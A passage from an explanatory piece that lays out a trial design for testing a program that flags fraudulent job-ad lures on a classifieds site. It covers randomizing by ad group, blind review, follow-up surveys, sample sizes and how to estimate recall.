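2. They group ads that share an account, phone number or company, and assign each group at random to one of two halves. Assigning single ads would put copies of one lure in both halves.
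3. In one half the site carries on as before. In the other it holds flagged ads until it has verified the employer, and writes to anyone who has already replied.
4. If anyone confirms a lure in either half, the site removes it and warns the applicants. The program scores the ads in the first half only after they have expired, so nobody sits on a warning.
5. Staff at the charity check a mixture of flagged and unflagged ads without knowing which are which.
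6. Three months later, the charity asks people who replied whether the job existed, whether they paid a fee and whether they travelled.

The comparison in step 6 matters most because it can show whether fewer people came to harm, but it needs a large trial. If one ad in 1,000 is a lure, a site with 10,000 ads would have about five lures in each half of the trial, too few for a useful comparison. A site with a million ads would have about 500 in each half.

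Measuring recall is the hardest part. If the program missed 60 lures among 990,000 unflagged ads, reviewers would have to read about 165,000 of those ads to find ten, which would take 16,500 hours at six minutes each. A faster method starts with lures found without the program and checks how many of them it had flagged. Suppose the charity hears about 40 confirmed lures on the site from applicants and former victims, and the program had flagged 24 of them. Its recall is then roughly 60%. The estimate will be too high if people mostly report crude lures that the program also finds easily, and with only 40 cases it could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction.

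Before the trial, the team should also have a model rewrite known lures and check how many the program still flags. The rewritten copies would stay in a private test set, since nobody should post a working lure to see who answers.

Outsiders cannot run such a trial without the site's help. Zhou and colleagues did not copy ads directly from Craigslist because of its strict rules against automated copying, and had to use sites that had reposted its ads. In the EU, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from the largest platforms to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. They could use this data to check removals and appeals, but only the site can decide which ads to hold.
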